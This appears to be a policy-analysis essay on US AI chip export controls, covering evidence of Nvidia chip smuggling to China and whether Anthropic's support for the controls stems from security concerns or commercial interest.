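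Megaspeed also figured in Jensen Huang's brief departure from Nvidia. On 8 November 2026 the company opened an investigation into his ties to Alice Huang, whom US officials suspect of spying for China. It announced his resignation on 12 November (Patience, 2026, *No Leather Jacket Required*). On 23 November the board voted unanimously to bring him back, saying that input from the US government had left it confident he was no risk to national security (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*). The input came from "senior levels", according to The New Indian Express (2026, *Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO after US government input*). President Trump had intervened on his behalf, and has acknowledged that a falling stock market was part of the reason. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026, *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, believed the resignation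 was directly tied to smuggling, but Huang's return eleven days later does not fit that inference especially well.

On 1 December two House committees questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours. His prepared statement still said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips. But according to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, Huang agreed under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China, which he had denied before. ABC News' *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's closed-door testimony released* (2026) reported that the committees published the transcript on 4 December.

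Two days after the interview, Huang made the admission in public, telling the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He placed the problem far down the supply chain, with "our customers' customers' customer". In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he added that no company can stop smuggling alone, and that he believes Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. He also said Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating.

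Huang therefore conceded that smuggling happens, but not that Nvidia knew about it. Senator Elizabeth Warren told the hearing that he had "repeatedly lied to the American people" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Nvidia replies that the government never formally warned it about Megaspeed, and Meeks has asked the administration why it didn't share its concerns. After Huang's concession, Nvidia can no longer dismiss smuggling itself as a tall tale, although he didn't estimate its scale.

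### What 1.5 gigawatts means

The largest estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, where Patel and colleagues wrote that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. That figure excludes the chips Nvidia designed to comply with US rules. It comes from a model of where every AI chip is made and where it goes. SemiAnalysis sells access to the model, so outsiders can check only the evidence it has published.

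*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) uses trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times more in servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports shipping to China. China records imports by where a product was made, while Taiwan records exports by where it sends them. If a server goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia and China counts an import from Taiwan.

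The gap also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell to China. SemiAnalysis identifies the AI servers by price. Shipments from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, far more than an ordinary server costs, and the average rose sharply in 2026. Nanos and colleagues put this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. Some of that could be H200s that entered China under licence, but if only 40,000 did, with eight in each $400,000 server, they would account for about $2 billion.

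Converting 1.5 gigawatts into a number of chips requires an assumption about how much power each chip uses, including its share of the power for the server, network and cooling. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, 1.5 gigawatts will run 1 million chips. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* implies 1 kilowatt per chip. At 2 kilowatts, a reasonable allowance for the newest Blackwell systems, the number would be 750,000.

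The trade statistics support only part of that million. An eight-chip server for $400,000 works out at $50,000 a chip, and the shipments that Alice Huang allegedly arranged work out at about $31,000 a chip. At those prices, $11 billion buys between 220,000 and 350,000 chips. The rest of the million would have to come from earlier years and from other routes, such as re-exports from the United States. SemiAnalysis believes these re-exports are the largest source but has not publicly documented them. Even if the million-chip estimate is much too high, Anthropic's "hundreds of millions of dollars" could still be too low. The estimate excludes legal rentals. Grunewald reckons that smuggled and remotely used chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

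This poses a problem for Amodei's case for export controls, which depended on smuggling staying small. He had thought a million chips would be physically difficult to smuggle, and that traders could hardly hide $10 billion of business. At $31,000 each, a million chips cost $31 billion, and even half of SemiAnalysis's figure would be well over $10 billion.

Amodei has a partial defense, because he was writing about well-enforced controls and these were not well enforced. That is why Anthropic wants more money for BIS and supports the Chip Security Act. But nobody has yet shown that better enforcement would stop a trade of this size, and Amodei was confident in 2025 because he thought such a trade would be hard to hide in the first place. Also in his favor, the smuggled chips are presumably scattered among many owners, and a lab needs them together to train one very large model.

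Export controls can still hold China back even if some chips are smuggled in. Nvidia legally shipped about a million H20s to China in 2024 alone, while smugglers have brought in roughly a million chips since the controls began in October 2022. The comparison is rough because the smuggled chips were mostly better than the H20, but it suggests that China would have bought many more chips if it could have done so legally. Nvidia could argue that so much smuggling supports Huang's view that the controls are a failure, but that would contradict its long-standing denials that the smuggling existed.

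## Do Anthropic's interests and conduct fit the charge?

Critics tend to run together the claims that Anthropic gains from chip controls, that it supports them because it gains, and that they are therefore bad policy. But people often gain from laws they would support anyway, so a gain does not establish a motive. A selfish motive also doesn't make a law bad. A company that makes smoke alarms, for example, may lobby for a law requiring them just to sell more of them, and the law can still save lives.

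Anthropic openly wants to slow Chinese laboratories down. The dispute is about why.

### What Anthropic stands to gain

In Anthropic's preferred scenario for 2028, Chinese companies "do not compete for global market share" except in a few autocracies, and the few laboratories that lead the field are all American. Anthropic would presumably be one of them, so the outcome it wants for security reasons would also give it close to the best market it could hope for. In the bad scenario, China wins customers abroad with models that are slightly worse but cheaper. Anthropic treats this as a security problem, because a government that supplies a country's AI infrastructure gains influence there. That concern is plausible, but Anthropic would also lose those customers.

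In July 2026, about 750,000 words of output cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable, $15 from Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 87 cents from DeepSeek's V4-Pro, according to *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026). Cheap models can hold down Anthropic's prices even for customers who stay. Patience (2026) writes in *Edition 15* that open-weight models don't need to win market share to set the price.

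Chip controls would relieve only part of this pressure. They limit how good the next Chinese model is, but American data centres can still run weights that are already public, without an export licence. Amazon's cloud has offered Kimi K3 alongside Claude since 18 September, according to an article on the Chinese portal Tencent News, *硅谷最牛兄妹档还在讲着最昂贵的故事，但中国大模型已把价格打到冰点* (roughly, "Silicon Valley's top siblings are still telling the most expensive story, but Chinese models have driven prices to freezing point"; 陈, 2026).

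Much of the pressure also comes from American companies. 陈 reports that OpenAI halved its price with GPT-6 in September. That month, developers on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, spent more in a week on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in two and a half years. The price businesses actually pay has fallen since March from $1.15 to $0.68 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Anthropic priced its Opus 5.5 model 20% below the previous version. Export controls do not reduce competition from OpenAI, or from Meta, which released the weights of an 816-billion-parameter model in October.

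Anthropic described some of these risks to investors when it filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the company warned that distillation could erode what sets its models apart and let competitors launch cheaper products, and that strict rules in the West could help rivals in less regulated regions grow faster. Companies list nearly every risk they can think of in these filings, so the warnings are weak evidence of how much Anthropic worries about China. But they make it hard to argue that the company overlooks its commercial interest in the matter.

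The filing also mentions ways export controls could hurt Anthropic. US restrictions have already affected how chips are allocated worldwide, and further changes could affect what the company pays for compute. China could also retaliate by restricting American models.

Anthropic could also gain if fewer exports left more chips for American buyers. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the company has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of compute and will need more. The GAIN AI Act would have helped it directly. The measure, which the Senate put into its version of the defence bill in October 2025, would have given US customers a right of first refusal on AI chips before a manufacturer could get permission to export them (CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI*). Congress left it out of the final bill.

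The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft backed the act, according to The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions*. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and Anthropic did not immediately respond to its request for comment (Ammon News' *Amazon, Microsoft Back Effort to Curb Nvidia's Exports to China*). Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025) quotes Nvidia's reply that its foreign sales "do not deprive U.S. customers of anything". Nvidia's statement is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim, in its April 2025 submission, that there were too few chips to build at full scale both in the US and abroad.

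If the report is right, security concerns explain this position less well than they explain Anthropic's others. A right of first refusal lets American buyers purchase the chips first, but allows a sale to China if they decline. Someone worried only about the Chinese military would prefer a ban. But American demand was so high that the act might have worked almost like a ban, and Anthropic may have backed it as the strongest measure that could pass.

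### Timing, costs and allies

Evidence about motive is most useful where security and profit point in different directions, and there isn't much of it.

Amodei was making the security argument before Chinese laboratories were serious competitors. In July 2023 he told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the US must secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to chips to the models on companies' servers, to keep its lead and keep the technology from bad actors. DeepSeek started that same month, and Anthropic's main rivals were OpenAI and Google. So Amodei did not invent the argument in response to DeepSeek's success. But "securing" a supply chain is much vaguer than the bans Anthropic has since asked for, and the company could have gained commercial reasons as well when Chinese models improved.

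Anthropic made its clearest financial sacrifice in September 2025. It already refused to serve customers in China, and it then stopped selling Claude to any company majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever that company was based. Amodei later put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars. Even $200 million would have been more than 4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, which 陈 gives as $4.59 billion. No law required the change, and a company that cared only about sales would probably have kept the customers.

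Anthropic did have a business reason, though. It said in its announcement that Chinese-controlled companies could be forced to cooperate with intelligence services, and could distil Claude and use the results to compete with American firms. Giving up some revenue to protect a much larger business can be profitable. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, so the revenue it gave up looks small in hindsight.

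Anthropic has also quarrelled with Nvidia, which sells it chips and in November 2025 agreed to invest up to $10 billion in it. Two months later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. His willingness to criticize a new investor's business is some evidence that he means what he says. But Anthropic also runs Claude on chips that Google and Amazon design, so a quarrel with Nvidia is less dangerous for it than for most AI companies.

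Anthropic continued to support chip controls after its own products came under an export restriction. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access for all customers until the department lifted the restrictions. Zhou reports that the company told investors this could happen again. If Anthropic had expected export controls to hurt only its rivals, this would have given it reason to reconsider. But chip controls and model controls are separate policies, and Anthropic can support one without the other.

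Anthropic gave up a lobbying ally when it left the Information Technology Industry Council in September 2026 over the three chip bills. The council told Curi that its opposition to the bills was the "broad consensus position" of its members. Leaving shows that Anthropic cares a good deal about the bills, but a company would also quit a trade group to save legislation that it expected to profit from.

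The comparison with OpenAI and Google is more informative. Both sell closed models and compete with Chinese laboratories, so weaker Chinese competition should benefit them much as it benefits Anthropic. Yet both belong to the council. If selling closed models were enough to make a company support the bills, they should have objected too. But both have other interests; Google, for example, designs AI chips and sells cloud computing around the world. A company can also stay in a trade group while disagreeing with one of its letters. The comparison makes a purely commercial explanation of Anthropic's position less likely but doesn't rule it out.

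Curi also reports that the conservative groups Heritage Action and American Compass support the bills. Neither sells AI models, so there must be reasons to want chip controls that are unrelated to Claude's market share. Those may not be Anthropic's reasons, though, since a company can use a good public argument for a private purpose.

Anthropic's legal form doesn't settle the question either. It is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit (Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026)). Its directors are therefore allowed to give up profit for security, but they are also allowed to count profit as one reason for a policy. Most likely, the company supports chip controls for the sake of both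 security and profit.

### The burden on open-weight developers

Chip controls do not distinguish between open and closed models. They limit Chinese laboratories whether or not those laboratories publish their weights, and they do not limit American laboratories that publish theirs. The controls mainly affect open models only because so many of China's best models are open.

Chip shortages may even encourage open release. 陈 explains that few businesses have enough compute to run Kimi K3 themselves, so Moonshot publishes the weights and asks cloud companies for up to 30% of the revenue. A laboratory with too few chips to serve its customers can let a cloud company such as Amazon serve them. If shortages lead more laboratories to do this, export controls could bring Anthropic more open-weight competition in the short run. But Anthropic wrote in May that Chinese laboratories seemed to be moving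 towards keeping their best models proprietary.

Amodei's two other requests, limits on distillation and mandatory safety testing, affect open models more directly. Many developers who rely on distillation publish their weights. In *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) argues that Anthropic opposes a ban while trying to prohibit whatever makes these models good. Masnick finds it especially hypocritical to call distillation theft, because the leading laboratories trained on other people's work and Anthropic paid a large settlement to authors after downloading pirated books. Anthropic's best answer is that it objects to the industrial-scale use of fraudulent accounts, not to learning from another model itself. But the authors also objected to how Anthropic got the books, so Masnick's comparison still partly holds.

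Mandatory testing would be harder for open models to pass, even under identical rules. The developer of a closed model can block dangerous requests, watch for misuse and fix problems after release. Users of an open model can remove its safeguards, so a sensible tester would have to test the model without them. A closed model and an open one with the same abilities could therefore get different results. That difference would reflect a real difference in risk, and Amodei would exempt less capable models, but mandatory testing would still give Anthropic an advantage.

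The effect of a testing requirement would depend heavily on how it treated untested Chinese models. Anthropic published Amodei's view that testing must be global to be effective and that China would have to take part. If the US acted alone in requiring tests and barred American companies from hosting models that had not passed, the rule could become the ban that Amodei says he doesn't want. He has not proposed that hosting restriction.

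The federal AI bill that Politico published in October 2026 shows what Anthropic was asking for in private. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the company had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices and that the draft put Anthropic's published proposals into legislative language (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, outside evaluators would assess AI companies for catastrophic risk, but the evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and the court would have to consider the harm to the developer. The bill would also override state laws on frontier AI.

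None of these provisions singles out open-weight models. Cheap evaluations and a high bar for blocking a model would also benefit rivals, so they would be a strange choice if Anthropic wanted safety rules to shut out competitors. Hashim accuses Anthropic of putting its business interests first, but he says those interests lie in protecting itself from the government. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite part of the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

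There is little other evidence that Anthropic lobbied for a ban. Advocates of open models blamed it for pushing the administration towards closed ones (*Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models*, 2026). Nearly 200 startups warned that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would hand the market to Anthropic (Constantin, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*, 2026). Anthropic may stand to benefit from a ban, but that does not show that it asked for one.

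Anthropic's lobbying on distillation is better documented. In June 2026 it wrote to the Senate Banking Committee accusing Alibaba of the largest known distillation campaign against it, and in July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation (Masnick). Sanctions on a Chinese laboratory could stop American companies from using its models, much as a ban would. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of October, the government had not put these laboratories on its trade blacklist, the Entity List. Anthropic had meanwhile introduced technical defences, such as preventing users from editing conversation histories to extract Claude's reasoning.

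### Do the controls slow Chinese laboratories?

The export controls can protect US security and Anthropic's sales only if they hold Chinese laboratories back. Evidence about whether they do therefore helps in judging the policy, but is of very little use in judging Anthropic's motive.

People in the Chinese industry report that the chip shortage hurts. Anthropic writes that executives at leading laboratories fear falling further behind and blame export controls. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company said that supplying restricted American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect. Anthropic chose these statements, and people who want more chips have a reason to complain. But these executives were contradicting the Chinese government, which says the controls are futile.

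Jensen Huang argues that the controls backfired by spurring Chinese companies to develop their own chips faster. Huawei's output so far does little to support this. In the analysis that put its total computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, the forecast for 2027 is 2%. Huawei's output could still be growing as its share falls, because Nvidia is growing very quickly, but Huawei is a long way from replacing the chips China can't buy. Anthropic also points out that China's big state chipmaking programmes began years before the controls. Huang's argument may hold up better over a decade, if guaranteed demand at home lets Huawei improve.

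The performance of Chinese models is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's case. Chhabra (2025) told senators that China "meaningfully lags only on compute", and Anthropic considers compute the most important factor, so one would expect Chinese models to be far less capable. Yet Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. Anthropic's goal for 2028 is a lead of 12 to 24 months.

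Anthropic explains the small gap by smuggling, rented chips and distillation. Smuggled and remotely used chips may make up almost half of China's AI compute, so the explanation has some merit, and the gap might be even smaller without controls. But this also makes the theory hard to test, because a large gap would be evidence that controls work, while Anthropic treats a small one as evidence that they should be stricter. The BIS rule on rented chips offers a partial test. If it is well enforced and Chinese models are still only three months behind in late 2027, the case for controls will look considerably weaker.

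Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave another reason for doubt in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026). He wrote that recent gains in ability have come mostly from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than more compute. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and developers typically get perhaps 40% of that in practice, so about 32,000 H100s could do 10^26 operations in three months. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia chips of that generation by January 2025. Export controls on the present scale are thus unlikely to stop a leading Chinese laboratory from doing a training run of this size.

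Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A laboratory finds better methods by running many experiments, most of which fail. Anthropic made the same argument in May, when it described better algorithms as a product of compute rather than a substitute for it. Chinese laboratories can copy some of these methods from published papers and learn others through distillation, but they need chips to discover new ones. The controls could therefore slow them down by limiting the number of experiments they can do, even when they have enough chips for the final training run.
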